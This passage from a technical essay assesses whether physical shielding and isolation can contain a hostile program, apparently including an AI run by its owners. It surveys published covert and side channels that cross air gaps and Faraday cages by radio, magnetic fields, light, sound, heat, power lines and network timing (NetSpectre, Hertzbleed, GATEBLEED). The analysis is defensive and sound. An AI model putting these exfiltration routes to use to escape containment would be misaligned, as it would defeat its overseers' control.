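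His guide is weak on combined channels. Several pairs of programs can use different channels at once, and their rates roughly add up. The Orange Book didn't require manufacturers to count the combined rate. A hundred channels of 0.09 bits per second would each be slow enough to ignore, but together they could carry 9 bits per second.

### Proofs that allow for leaks

Cryptographers have tried to build the defender's calculation into their proofs. Conventional proofs about a cipher assume that an attacker sees only what goes into the device and what comes out. In *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004), Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin also let the attacker measure the device while it works, and they set out axioms about what such measurements can reveal. The best-known axiom is that only computation leaks information, and under this axiom a key stored in memory leaks nothing until the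 device uses it.

Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak used this axiom in *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (2008) to design a cipher that stays secure despite a leak at every step. At each step, the attacker picks a function of whatever data the device is using and learns a limited number of bits of the result. The proof holds whether those bits come from power, sound or timing. The device then replaces the data it has used. Over the years, the attacker may collect far more bits than the device can hold, but still can't predict the device's next output. The method is like changing keys often, with a proof that the new keys stay secret.

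The proof needs the axiom because the device calculates its future keys from its current memory. If a leak could depend on the whole memory, the attacker could choose a function that computes the key the device will use a thousand steps later, and learn a little more of that key at each step until then. Dziembowski and Pietrzak therefore split the memory into two halves that the device uses in turn. Under the axiom, the half not in use leaks nothing, so no single leak can depend on both halves.

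*Lest We Remember* (2008), by J. Alex Halderman and colleagues, showed that data in a computer's memory can be read after the power is cut. Ordinary memory chips hold each bit as an electric charge, which takes a while to drain away. In what is called a *cold-boot attack*, Halderman and colleagues cut a computer's power, restarted it with a small program of their own, and copied what was left in memory, including the keys to encrypted disks. When they first cooled the chips to about −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed-air spray, fewer than 1 percent of the bits had typically changed after ten minutes without power, which is long enough to move the chips to another machine.

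A cold-boot attacker needs physical access to the computer, so the axiom may still be reasonable for a machine in a guarded room. *Simultaneous Hardcore Bits and Cryptography against Memory Attacks* (Adi Akavia, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, 2009) drops the axiom and lets leaks depend on everything in memory, as long as the total leakage stays well below the length of the key. This covers an attacker who gets part of the key, but not one who copies nearly all of it, as Halderman and colleagues did.

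NetSpectre creates a different difficulty, because the attacker chooses which data the processor handles. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. The attacker trains the server's processor to guess wrongly, so that it briefly reads memory that the program's own checks put out of bounds. The axiom still holds, since only data that the processor handles leaks, but a designer who looked only at the program would wrongly conclude that those data were at rest.

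All these proofs also take the number of leaked bits per step as given, so someone still has to measure it on the real device (premise 3). A recording of a chip's power use can contain millions of readings, and it is hard to show that no analysis could extract more than, say, ten useful bits from them. The proofs also assume that nobody can break the underlying cipher by mathematics alone, which a superhuman hacker might be able to do. Shannon's limit doesn't depend on any such assumption.

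### Why the limit doesn't carry over to influence

A defender who knows that at most 60 bits have leaked also knows at most how much closer the attacker is to the secret. But she can't tell how much harm 60 incoming bits have done from their number alone, because they may have done nothing or may have switched off the alarm. If she lets in k-bit messages, she has to know that all 2ᵏ possible messages are harmless.

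She can test every possible message if the messages are very short. At a trillion tests per second, testing every four-byte message would take a few thousandths of a second, and testing every eight-byte message would take seven months. Sixteen-byte messages would take about 10¹⁹ years, and a 1,500-byte packet, which has 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, would take far longer. If the machine remembers earlier messages, she has to test sequences of them, so two eight-byte messages take as long to test as one sixteen-byte message.

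Changing one bit can be enough for an attack if the attacker can choose which bit. On ordinary PC processors, the instruction "jump if equal" has the code 01110100 and "jump if not equal" has the code 01110101. Suppose a program uses the first to admit users whose password matches the stored one. If an attacker flips the last bit of that instruction in memory, the program will instead admit everyone whose password is wrong. If a bank stores a balance as a whole number of pence, changing its 31st binary digit from 0 to 1 adds more than £10 million.

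Gligor notes in his guide that covert channels can carry orders as well as secrets. He describes an accounts program that prints signed cheques and contains hidden hostile code. Someone with no authority over payments sends instructions to that code through a covert channel, and the program prints cheques it shouldn't. At 0.1 bits per second, the rate below which the Orange Book required nothing, the sender would need 100 seconds to pick one payee from a prearranged list of a thousand, and 10 seconds to send a simple order to go ahead.

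Lampson distinguished the danger that a service might leak data from the danger that it might not do what its owner promised. He knew of no general technical remedy for the second except certifying the program. He noted that wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence for a claim, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. Such evidence helps a customer with a bad invoice, but not someone who believes that the first serious failure would be fatal.

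## What shielding stops and what passes through it

Shannon's formula depends on the signal's strength where the attacker listens, and premise 3 of the reply from physics is that engineers can measure that strength and keep it low. Governments have been doing this for decades and can block radio and light very well. Slow changes in magnetic fields, temperature or the current a machine draws escape more easily.

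### Decibels and skin depth

Engineers measure how much a barrier weakens a signal in *decibels* (dB). Every 10 dB divides the signal's power by ten, so 20 dB divides it by a hundred and 100 dB by ten billion. Power is proportional to the square of the field's strength, so a 100 dB barrier cuts an electric or magnetic field to a hundred-thousandth of its strength.

A Faraday cage works because radio waves drive currents in the metal, and these currents oppose the wave as it goes deeper. The field drops to about 37 percent of its strength within one *skin depth*:

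δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency, and μ is the metal's permeability, which measures how strongly it concentrates magnetic fields. Each skin depth of metal absorbs 8.7 dB. For copper the formula gives:

| Frequency | Skin depth | Absorbed by 1 mm of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz (mobile phones) | 0.002 mm | 4,200 dB |
| 1 MHz (AM radio) | 0.065 mm | 130 dB |
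| 10 kHz | 0.65 mm | 13 dB |
| 50 Hz (mains electricity) | 9.2 mm | 0.9 dB |
| 4.7 Hz | 30 mm | 0.3 dB |

At 1 GHz the copper sheet is 485 skin depths thick and weakens a signal by 4,200 dB, so no transmitter could be strong enough for anyone to detect it through the sheet. Any radio signal that escapes from a copper room gets out another way, such as through the door, joints, vents or cables. A slot leaks almost freely once it is half a wavelength long (15 cm at 1 GHz), however narrow it is. By a common rule of thumb, a slot a tenth as long still lets through one percent of the power. Builders therefore weld or solder the joints and line the door frame with springy metal fingers.

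An unfiltered wire that runs through a shielded wall picks up signals inside and radiates them outside. Glass fibre doesn't conduct, so builders can bring data in on a fibre that passes through a narrow metal tube. A tube four times as long as it is wide weakens radio waves by more than 100 dB if their wavelength is much greater than the tube's width. A honeycomb of such tubes lets in air while still weakening radio waves.

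### TEMPEST

Governments call the practice of limiting emanations TEMPEST, after an American code name. According to a history that the US National Security Agency later declassified, it goes back to 1943, when an engineer at Bell Laboratories noticed that an oscilloscope across the room jumped whenever an encryption machine advanced a step. The army doubted that this mattered. Bell's engineers then set up their equipment across the street from an army cipher office in New York, about 25 metres away, recorded for an hour, and worked out about three quarters of the secret text from the recording.

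The remedies have changed little since. Manufacturers build equipment that radiates less, and its owners put it in shielded rooms, filter the power lines, and keep wires that carry secrets away from wires that leave the building. They also control the ground around the building. *ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) calls this zoning and cites the NATO standards SDIP-27 and SDIP-28, which set out where people may use electronic equipment. Public accounts of SDIP-27 give three grades of equipment, for places where an attacker could get within about 1, 20 or 100 metres. The exact emission limits are secret. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the signal is 40 dB weaker at 100 metres than at one.

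Testers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and measure how much of the signal is lost on the other side, at a list of frequencies. A typical specification requires a loss of about 100 dB at radio frequencies and much less for magnetic fields at a few kilohertz, and has no requirement at 50 Hz. The test certificate covers only the frequencies on the list. It also goes out of date, because the metal fingers around the door wear out and get dirty.

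Suppose a hostile program can make its computer radiate a microwatt of radio power inside a room with 100 dB of shielding. The shield lets 10⁻¹⁶ watts through, and a one-square-metre antenna 100 metres away catches about eight millionths of that. By the formula for very weak signals, this could carry up to 0.3 bits per second against the noise of a room-temperature receiver, so a 256-bit key could in theory leak in 15 minutes. Another 40 dB, from a second shell for instance, would raise the time to more than three months. Real receivers do worse than the formula, and other radio signals in cities would interfere, but the example shows why a room that passes its test can still be inadequate for keys.

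### Radio from memory and graphics cards

The radio signal from memory traffic in the quiz dialogue comes from *GSMem* (Guri, Kachlon and colleagues, 2015), in which a program made a computer transmit on mobile-phone frequencies. The program moves data to memory in bursts, over several channels at once, and the wires between processor and memory act as an antenna. After the researchers planted their own code in the firmware that runs a phone's radio, the phone picked up the signal from 1 to 5.5 metres away, at only one or two bits per second. A dedicated receiver extended the range to over 30 metres.

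Such tests make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. Trovato and colleagues (2024) note that earlier experiments with radio covert channels needed the target to be the only computer within range, whereas nearby machines in an office add interference. The link may also fail when someone moves the receiver, and the signal from memory is unstable because it depends on how the processor schedules its work.

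*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the security conference NDSS, describes an attack called ModelSpy. GSMem is a covert channel, but ModelSpy is a side channel and needs no hostile program on the computer. An AI model is a stack of layers, and each type of layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern while a graphics card (GPU) runs it. This memory traffic changes the strength of the radio signal that the card constantly emits. The researchers recorded the signal at about 5 GHz, with an antenna and receiver that fit in a backpack, and trained a neural network to turn it into a list of the model's layers.

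Radio recordings are slow to label by hand, so the network first learned from memory logs, which a computer can collect and label automatically, of 2,300 model designs. It then trained on radio recordings of another 260 designs. In tests on 260 designs it had never seen, it assigned 97.6 percent of the moments in a recording to the right type of layer and got 94 percent of the layers' settings right.

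These figures come from five consumer GPUs with the antenna one metre away, and from a network trained on the same model of card. In further tests on one of the cards, a wall of wood, concrete or glass lowered the accuracy only from 97.1 to about 96 percent. Distance lowered it more, to 86.7 percent at five metres and 42.3 percent at seven. When the network was trained on one generation of cards and tested on another, accuracy averaged 70.5 percent. Small errors also add up in a deep model. For variants of ResNet-101, a well-known image-recognition network, correcting the recovered list took edits equal in number to a fifth of its length.

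ModelSpy doesn't recover the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so a thief would know how the model is built but would still have to train it. Xiao and colleagues also leave large models spread over many GPUs to future work. They propose jamming the signal or running dummy models alongside the real one, and don't discuss shielding, although metal rooms are best at stopping signals like this one, at 5 GHz. *Kraken* (2026) recovers weights from a GPU's emanations, but at close range. It reports only early evidence that language models leak at a distance of a metre, through glass.

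Covert channels have drawn more scepticism than side channels. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, linked to a profile of the Ben-Gurion group, and readers objected that somebody must already have infected the machine, and that anyone who can do that doesn't need clever transmissions. Another reader answered that the attacker needs access only once and can then collect new data for as long as the program runs, as with a bug planted in an office. Malware has reached isolated machines on USB sticks. The objection doesn't apply if the attacker is an AI that its owners run on the machine, because the hostile program is there from the start.

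### Magnetic fields through a Faraday cage

A compass works inside a copper Faraday cage, because copper has no effect on a steady magnetic field and little on one that changes slowly. Guri and colleagues used this in ODINI. Their program makes the processor's cores alternate between work and rest, up to 50 times a second. The current from the power supply rises and falls in step, and so does the magnetic field around the wires. The program needs no special permissions and also works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer used to isolate untrusted software.

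At one bit per second, an off-the-shelf magnetic sensor received data from a desktop PC without errors at 60 cm, but a tenth of the bits were wrong at a metre. With good error correction, about half a bit per second would still get through reliably at a metre, enough to send a 256-bit key in eight minutes. The highest rate, 40 bits per second, worked without errors only within about 5 cm, and at 20 cm between 20 and 30 percent of the bits were wrong.

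In the test with a cage, the PC was inside it and a sensor a metre away picked up a steady 4.7 Hz tone, not quite twice as strong as the background. The tone carried no message, and the error rates come from separate tests whose description doesn't mention a cage. But based on the table of skin depths, a millimetre of copper absorbs only 0.3 dB at that frequency, so a message would probably have got through.

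A closed box shields slightly more than absorption alone would, because the field also drives currents around the walls that oppose the field. Guri and colleagues calculate that metal cubes with walls up to 3 mm thick provide at most 5 dB of shielding in total below 50 Hz. The figure depends on the metal and the size of the box. For a copper sphere one metre across with 1 mm walls, a standard formula gives 12 dB at 50 Hz but only 0.5 dB at 4.7 Hz. An attacker can therefore get past such a shield by signalling more slowly.

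The receiver can be an ordinary phone. In *MAGNETO*, Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici (2018) picked up a computer's magnetic signals with a phone's built-in magnetic sensor, even when the phone was in airplane mode or in a case that blocks all its radios. Requiring visitors to use airplane mode or such a case is therefore not enough. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of attacks on air-gapped computers, lists other magnetic transmitters, including hard disks and the picture on a screen.

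GPUs transmit more strongly than processors because they draw more current, around 30 amperes in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026). Switching a GPU between working and resting, as ODINI does with processor cores, sent less than 10 bits per second. The researchers reached 133 by alternating single calculations with single memory operations, which makes the magnetic field vary much faster. This signal escaped a Faraday cage, but they could read it from no more than 35 cm away. The same GPU activity also gives off radio waves at around a gigahertz or more, which they received at the same rate from 14 metres away with a directional antenna. A shield would stop the radio waves, so an attacker facing a good cage has only the magnetic signal and must get a sensor within 35 cm.

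Distance is the cheapest defence. The magnetic field around a computer falls with roughly the cube of the distance, so the field at a sensor ten times as far away is about a thousand times weaker, a drop of 60 dB. A sensor a thousand times as sensitive can therefore work from only about ten times as far away.

Where builders can't rely on distance, they can use mu-metal, a nickel-iron alloy that draws in magnetic fields and leads them around the room. Its permeability can be 20,000 times that of copper, which reduces its skin depth at 50 Hz to about 0.4 mm. Guri and colleagues call such shielding impractical except for special military or scientific purposes, because the rooms need several layers of metal, weigh several tons and are expensive. They also suggest jamming with commercial generators that produce fields hundreds of times stronger than a processor's.

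Hospitals already use magnetically shielded rooms to record the faint magnetic fields of the brain. Germany's national metrology institute has one in Berlin with seven layers of mu-metal. It weakens even a field that takes 100 seconds to complete a cycle by a factor of about 75,000, or 97 dB. The institute built the room to keep fields out, but a shell like this also keeps them in.

### Light

Any opaque wall stops light, so the danger comes from lamps and screens that somebody outside can see. *PowerHammer* (2018) summarises an attack called aIR-Jumper, in which malware on an isolated network flashes the infrared lamps of security cameras to send data out. Each camera could send about 20 bits per second over tens of metres. The cameras also detect infrared, so an accomplice with an infrared lamp could send data in at more than 100 bits per second from hundreds of metres away. Hard-disk lights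 can send about 4,000 bits per second to a suitable receiver, and the Ben-Gurion group read one through a window from a drone.

Reading a key from a power light, the first feat in the quiz, is a side-channel attack. Ben Nassi and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Video-Based Cryptanalysis*. A power light dims or brightens slightly as a chip on the same power supply draws more or less current. The researchers used a hijacked security camera 16 metres away to film the light on a smart-card reader, and recovered the card's 256-bit signing key from about an hour of video. They also recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light of a pair of speakers connected to the same USB hub as the phone.

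A camera recording 60 frames per second can measure a light far more than 60 times per second, because it reads each frame line by line. If the light fills the picture, every line is a separate measurement, and an iPhone takes about 60,000 of them per second. The attacker therefore needs a clear view of the light and enough zoom to fill the picture with it. The device must also keep using its key throughout the recording.

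Both devices also ran cryptographic code with known weaknesses. The smart card took slightly less time to sign when certain secret numbers were small, and the video showed when each signature began and ended. *Constant-time code*, whose running time doesn't depend on secret data, would have protected the card even with the camera recording. Covering the light with black tape would also have protected it.

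### Sound, vibration and heat

Components on a circuit board whine faintly, and the pitch depends on what the processor is doing. In 2013, Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered a 4,096-bit key from a laptop within an hour by sending it messages to decrypt and listening with a sensitive microphone four metres away. The Ben-Gurion group's Fansmitter program creates a covert channel by changing the speed of the computer's fan. A phone up to eight metres away could pick up as many as 900 bits an hour.

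Heavy walls are the usual way to block sound. Doubling a wall's mass blocks about 6 dB more, but halving the sound's frequency cancels that gain. To keep vibration from passing into the floor, engineers put machines on springs, which work only at frequencies well above the one at which the machine naturally bounces on them. Low frequencies therefore get through walls and springs more easily than high ones, as they do through copper.

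Heat is the slowest carrier. In BitWhisper, another Ben-Gurion experiment, one computer ran heavy workloads to warm the air, and temperature sensors inside a second computer detected the change. The two could exchange between one and eight bits an hour at distances up to 40 cm, so sending a 256-bit key would take at least 32 hours.

No wall can hold heat in indefinitely, because a computer overheats unless the energy that enters it gets out. A wall can smooth out changes in temperature, however, and the mathematics is the same as for skin depth. In concrete, an hourly temperature cycle fades to 37 percent of its strength within about 3 cm, so a wall 30 cm thick weakens it by a factor of about 40,000. A daily cycle passes through the same wall with about a ninth of its strength.

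Most of the heat leaves through the cooling system rather than the wall. If the cooling water runs into a tank holding a tonne of water, an extra kilowatt for an hour warms the tank by nearly 0.9 °C, which a household thermometer would show. A better method is to keep the total power constant with a heater in the room that draws more when the computer draws less. If the heater matches the computer's variation to within one percent, it reduces the signal by 40 dB.

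### The power cord

The current in a power cord follows the computer's workload, which makes the cord both a side channel and a possible transmitter. The malware in *PowerHammer* varies the workload to send data. It sent 1,000 bits per second to a sensor on the wiring near the computer's outlet, but only 10 bits per second to one at the building's main electrical panel, where the current of many other devices masks much of the signal.

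The filters on a shielded room's supply remove fast variations like these. But they have to let the 50 Hz mains current through, so they can't hide slower changes, such as a computer drawing more power in one minute than in the next. The heater that keeps the total constant would hide most of this too. The owners could also run the computer from a battery inside the room, with no power cord to the outside. A 75 kWh pack from an electric car would run a 500-watt computer for six days, but a server with eight large GPUs, which can draw 10 kilowatts, would drain it in seven and a half hours.

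### How much attenuation builders can buy

Premise 3 holds up well for one machine in one room. A copper shell with welded seams blocks radio, a second shell adds attenuation, and mu-metal or a few metres of empty space deals with magnetic fields. All of this uses existing technology, and the owner can measure each barrier once it is built. But the cost rises steeply with the size of the machine. A company that trains AI models on tens of thousands of GPUs can't run them on batteries, and the building needs large openings for cooling and many people coming in to make repairs. A door left open provides no attenuation, and every opening is another place to test.

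Copper, heavy walls, springs, concrete and power filters all stop fast changes better than slow ones. An unnoticed leak is therefore most likely to be slow, which limits how much data it can carry per second. A channel only a hundredth of a hertz wide can carry at most about 0.1 bits per second by Shannon's formula, even if the signal is a thousand times stronger than the noise.

An emanation unknown to physics would have to pass almost unweakened through copper, mu-metal and concrete and still affect a detector. Gravity does this, because an instrument can respond to a field without absorbing much of it, so the unknown emanation would probably resemble a long-range force. Physicists have searched for extra forces by comparing how different materials fall, and the MICROSCOPE satellite found no difference to about one part in 10¹⁵. Any such force between ordinary lumps of matter must therefore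 be far weaker than gravity, and even the gravitational pull of Cohen's operator was barely detectable.

Those experiments don't directly rule out a force that appears only when a chip is computing. But laboratories around the world keep their most delicate instruments next to working computers, and researchers spend much of their time tracking down unexplained noise in those instruments. By now they would probably have noticed an effect strong enough to carry a message.

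## Reading secrets through physical effects over a network

Even a server in a perfectly shielded room has to reply to its users, and the timing of those replies can reveal secrets. The secret alters the physical state of the processor, which delays some of its work and so changes when a reply reaches the attacker. Many experts used to think that these delays were too small to measure unless the attacker held the device or ran a program on it.

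In *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical* (2003), David Brumley and Dan Boneh showed that this was wrong. They attacked a web server that used OpenSSL, a popular encryption library, to decrypt messages with an RSA private key. Anyone who learns the two secret prime numbers behind an RSA key can work out the key. OpenSSL's running time changed abruptly when the number in a message passed one of these primes, so they could search for the prime by sending numbers and timing the replies to tell whether each was too high or too low. They needed only the first half of the prime's digits, because a known mathematical method supplies the rest. The attack took a few hours over a local network.

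OpenSSL's developers responded by turning on *blinding*, which multiplies each incoming number by a random one before decryption and corrects for it afterwards. The attacker no longer knows which number the server is decrypting. Programmers also put more effort into writing constant-time code. Both remedies address delays caused by software, but the processor also causes delays of its own.

### NetSpectre

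When a processor guesses wrongly which instructions come next, it discards the results of running them but leaves physical traces, such as data it moved into its cache. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks in which a hostile program causes wrong guesses while the processor is running someone else's code, then looks for the traces. Later that year *NetSpectre* described how to do this without running any program on the target.

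The target must already contain two pieces of code, a *leak gadget* and a *transmit gadget*, that the attacker can trigger over the network. Suppose a server keeps a list of 1,000 yes-or-no settings. When a request asks about a position in the list, the leak gadget checks that the position is below 1,000, looks up the setting and, if it is a yes, uses a variable called "flag". The attack then goes like this:

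1. The attacker asks about valid positions many times, so that the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker downloads a large file from the server, which pushes the flag out of the cache.
3. The attacker asks about a position far beyond the end of the list, where the memory happens to hold one bit of a secret key. The processor expects the check to succeed, so it reads the bit early and, if the bit is 1, loads the flag into the cache. Then it finds that the check has failed and discards the result.
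4. The attacker sends a request that makes the transmit gadget use the flag, and times the reply, which comes slightly sooner if the flag is in the cache.

The server's software behaves correctly throughout, and no reply contains the secret bit. The attacker repeats the steps about a million times to average out the network's jitter. On a laptop processor with a three-megabyte cache, a 590-kilobyte file was enough to push the flag out of the cache at least 99 percent of the time. This version of the attack produced the lower of NetSpectre's two local rates, 15 bits an hour.

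A faster version replaces the cache with part of the processor's AVX unit, which does arithmetic on several numbers at once. To save energy, the processor switches off half of this unit after about a millisecond without use. An instruction that needs that half takes 576 clock cycles on average when the half is off and 210 when it is on. This difference of 366 cycles is more than twice the one the researchers measured for the cache. The attacker also just waits a millisecond for the unit to reset, instead of downloading a file each time. The AVX version leaks 60 bits an hour locally and 3 an hour in Google's cloud, where the cache version leaks 1.

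The AVX version also showed that a remedy can leave a physical effect in place. Intel and AMD recommended inserting an instruction that makes the processor wait for the result of a check before it continues. In the researchers' tests, this stopped the processor from running the forbidden instruction early, but the processor still powered up the AVX unit in preparation, which was enough for the attack to work. They thought programmers could prevent this by placing the waiting instruction differently.

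These results call for caution mainly because the researchers wrote the victim program themselves and put both gadgets in it. They say that such gadgets are common in network software, but they didn't read a secret from a server that somebody else had built. Gadgets in the operating system's core can expose nearly all of the computer's memory, whereas those in an ordinary application expose only that application's memory. Moderate load on the server didn't hinder the attack, and even helped slightly by clearing the cache faster.

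A weaker gadget, which reveals only whether a memory address is in use, can still help an attacker. Operating systems load programs at random places in memory so that an attacker who has found a bug doesn't know which addresses to target. Linux has about a billion possible places, so identifying the right one takes 30 bits of information, which NetSpectre could obtain in about two hours. Knowing the location makes other bugs easier to exploit, though the attacker still needs one of those bugs to take control of the machine.

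In *Timeless Timing Attacks* (2020), Tom Van Goethem and colleagues avoided much of the network noise by putting two requests into a single packet, so that both reached the server together after the same delays. The attacker looks at which reply comes back first and doesn't need a clock. Over the internet, they could detect timing differences as small as 100 nanoseconds, close to the 70 nanoseconds of NetSpectre's cache signal. The method works only on servers that handle the two requests at the same time, but many web servers do. It is therefore risky to rely on a noise figure that assumes the attacker will time one reply after another.

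### Hertzbleed

Constant-time code is supposed to take the same number of clock cycles whatever the secret is, but the length of each cycle depends on the processor's frequency. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella et al., 2022) showed that on modern Intel and AMD processors, this frequency can depend on the data being processed.

The power a processor draws depends on how many ones the data contain and how many bits change from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues ran the same instructions repeatedly on an Intel desktop processor and changed only the data. Going from all zeros to all ones raised the power by up to 1.1 watts, from a little over 26 watts. A busy processor can exceed its power budget for several seconds before lowering its frequency to stay within the budget. In one test, the processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz and spent more time at the lower frequency when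 the data contained more ones, so the same number of cycles took longer.

The processor adjusts its frequency according to its average power over millions of cycles, so a single bit of a key normally makes no visible difference. An attacker therefore needs a program in which one bit changes a lot of later work. Wang and colleagues found this in SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers. They crafted messages that make SIKE's calculation get stuck at zero if a chosen bit of the server's key differs from the bit before it, but let it continue normally if the two bits are equal. When the calculation is stuck, the processor handles almost nothing but zeros, so it draws less power and finishes sooner. The attacker can then work out the key one bit at a time, using the bits already known to find the next.

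The attacking computer and the server were on the same network, with a round-trip time of 688 microseconds. Against CIRCL, a library from the internet company Cloudflare, the attacker sent 300 copies of the crafted message at once and timed how long the server took to answer them all. The server took at most 660.2 milliseconds if the calculation got stuck and at least 662.5 if it didn't. The attacker repeated this 400 times for each bit, which added up to about 44 million requests for the whole key. Recovering the 378-bit key took 36 hours. Against Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH library, where the signal was fainter, the attacker sent 1,000 copies at a time and needed 89 hours. In both cases the attacker found the last 14 bits by trying all 16,384 combinations.

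The 2.3-millisecond difference is more than three times the whole round-trip time and over 30,000 times NetSpectre's 70 nanoseconds. Wang and colleagues tested only a short connection, but a delay that large should be measurable from much farther away. The attacker created it by making the server do hundreds of long calculations whose speed all depended on the same bit.

Both libraries used constant-time code. SIKE also came with a proof of security and a check that rejects badly formed messages, and none of the attacker's messages would have passed it. But the server runs the check only after it has done the slow part of the calculation with its secret key. The proof covers the content of the server's replies but not their timing, so it was still valid even though the server was leaking its key.

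Cloudflare and Microsoft fixed their libraries by checking each message before using the secret key. This made the calculation 5 percent slower in Cloudflare's CIRCL and 11 percent slower in Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH. Owners can also turn off the feature that lets a processor run above its base frequency. This prevented the leak in tests with standard settings, but it slows down everything else on the machine. Intel said at the time that it didn't consider the attack practical outside a laboratory.

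About six weeks after the Hertzbleed announcement, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a mathematical attack that recovers a SIKE key from public information alone. It broke the weakest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack doesn't use timing, so the repaired libraries were as vulnerable to it as the old ones. The frequency effect remains, and in a 2023 follow-up paper Wang and colleagues used it against constant-time implementations of the signature scheme ECDSA and the encryption scheme Classic McEliece.

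Hertzbleed requires a server that uses the same key for millions of requests, a processor busy enough to reach its power limit, and a calculation that magnifies the effect of a single bit. Unlike NetSpectre, it doesn't need a gadget that reads forbidden memory, but it can reveal only data the processor is working on.

### GATEBLEED

Recent Intel server processors contain AMX, a unit that multiplies matrices for AI programs. Like the AVX unit, it powers down when idle to save energy, but it takes far longer to wake up. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found five power stages that Intel hadn't documented. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit was just in use, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after increasingly long pauses. The longest delay is about ten microseconds. Fixing the processor's frequency, which stops Hertzbleed, doesn't remove these delays.

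In their remote test, the researchers used the AMX unit in place of NetSpectre's AVX unit, with a gadget in the server that multiplies matrices only if a secret bit is 1. The attacker's computer was one hop away on a university network that carries tens of terabytes of traffic a day. The attacker read one bit every 15 seconds. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key would take a little over an hour.

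Kalyanapu and colleagues say this is 70,000 times faster than the AVX signal on the same network, where they say NetSpectre couldn't reliably read one byte. They conclude that earlier attacks fail in realistic conditions. I doubt their measurements support that conclusion. The random delays on their connection had a standard deviation of 30,000 cycles, or about 15 microseconds, which is almost the same as on NetSpectre's laboratory network. The AVX signal on their server was about 150 cycles. By the averaging rule, an attacker would need nearly 900,000 measurements per bit to detect it, but their published comparison used 1,000, while *NetSpectre* used a million. The new attack is four times as fast as NetSpectre's best rate.

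They also report that Hertzbleed failed on their network, which they attribute to timing differences of less than 200 cycles. But the difference in the SIKE attack was over two milliseconds, or millions of cycles, so their test apparently used a much weaker signal and is weak evidence about the original attack. They do show convincingly that a new power-saving feature can produce a signal over a hundred times stronger than the AVX signal. A defender who had calculated in 2018 how many requests an attacker would need for each bit would have had to lower that number considerably after buying a new processor.

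Most of the other experiments in *GATEBLEED* are local. In one of them, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular text was in an AI model's training data. The model stops halfway through its calculation if it is confident of the answer, which happens more often with texts it has seen in training. The attacker runs a program on the same processor core and times its own matrix multiplications to learn whether the model has just used the AMX unit. This identified 78 percent of the training texts and wrongly picked out 16 percent of the others. The researchers also found that stopping early shortened the time such a model took to give a complete answer by about 500,000 cycles, and they argue that somebody could detect this difference remotely. However, a model that skips half of its layers would answer sooner on any hardware, so the AMX unit probably contributes little to the difference.

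Another local experiment used a model that sends each input to one of two subnetworks, and the attacker tried to learn which one. The attacker was always right when the subnetworks differed by at least eight layers, but did no better than chance when they differed by two. The researchers built this model and trained it on only 784 English sentences, so the result may not apply to large commercial models.

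Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 the computer maker Lenovo released a firmware update that deals with the longest delays. Keeping the AMX unit permanently powered up would remove the signal but raise power consumption by as much as 12 percent, and keeping it permanently in its low-power state would make programs 35 percent slower. Writing the model as constant-time code would slow it down even more. A model that normally uses 2 of its 16 subnetworks for each input would have to run all 16 and discard most of the results, which could take eight times as long.

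### What crossed the wall

Suppose the owner of one of these servers moves it into a copper room with welded seams and connects it to the outside by a glass fibre. The room passes every test for radio, sound and magnetic fields, but the attacks work exactly as before because the server sends the signal over the link that its owner left open on purpose. Inspecting the content of the replies wouldn't help either, because every reply contains only what it should.

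This is consistent with Shannon's limit, which applies to the whole signal on a cable, including the moment at which each packet starts. Information in the timing therefore counts towards the capacity as much as information in the text. The leaked information was also a tiny part of the traffic. If each of NetSpectre's million replies filled only 64 bytes, the smallest packet that Ethernet allows, the server would send half a billion ordinary bits for every secret one. The owner was right about the link's maximum capacity but wrong to assume that the link carried only what her software wrote to it, so premise 4 of the reply from physics fails here.

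She could calculate a separate limit for the timing. If each reply can leave at any point within a millisecond and the attacker can tell times a microsecond apart, there are 1,000 possible times, so the timing of each reply can carry at most about 10 bits. At 1,000 replies a second, that is 10,000 bits per second. The limit is valid, but it is about 150,000 times higher than the rate of the fastest remote attack here, and it would allow a 256-bit key to leak in less than a thirtieth of a second.

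*NetSpectre* says that nobody had a technique for finding all the covert channels in a system, and Lampson doubted in 1973 that anyone would find such a technique. The cache, the AVX unit, the clock frequency and the AMX unit are different mechanisms, and a better attacker would probably find more. But an attacker who can only send requests and time the replies can observe any of these mechanisms only as a delay in a reply. A defender who controls when replies leave, for instance by sending them on a fixed schedule, doesn't need to know which part of the processor caused the delay. This is still an argument from physics, but it concerns one way out of the machine rather than every physical effect inside it.

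### Faster attacks from inside the machine

An attacker who can run a program on the target avoids network noise and can read secrets thousands of times faster. Researchers keep finding new versions of Spectre that work this way, and news reports don't always make clear that these attacks aren't remote.

The latest attack is *Branch Target Reuse*, published in September 2026 by VUSec, the security group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. It exploits software that translates a program into machine code while running it, as web browsers do to speed up the code in web pages. When this software has finished with a piece of machine code, it puts new code in the same memory. The processor may still have a record of where a jump led in the old code, and it briefly starts running the new code from that point. The attacker writes the new code so that it is harmless when run from the beginning but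 reveals secrets when the processor starts in the middle.

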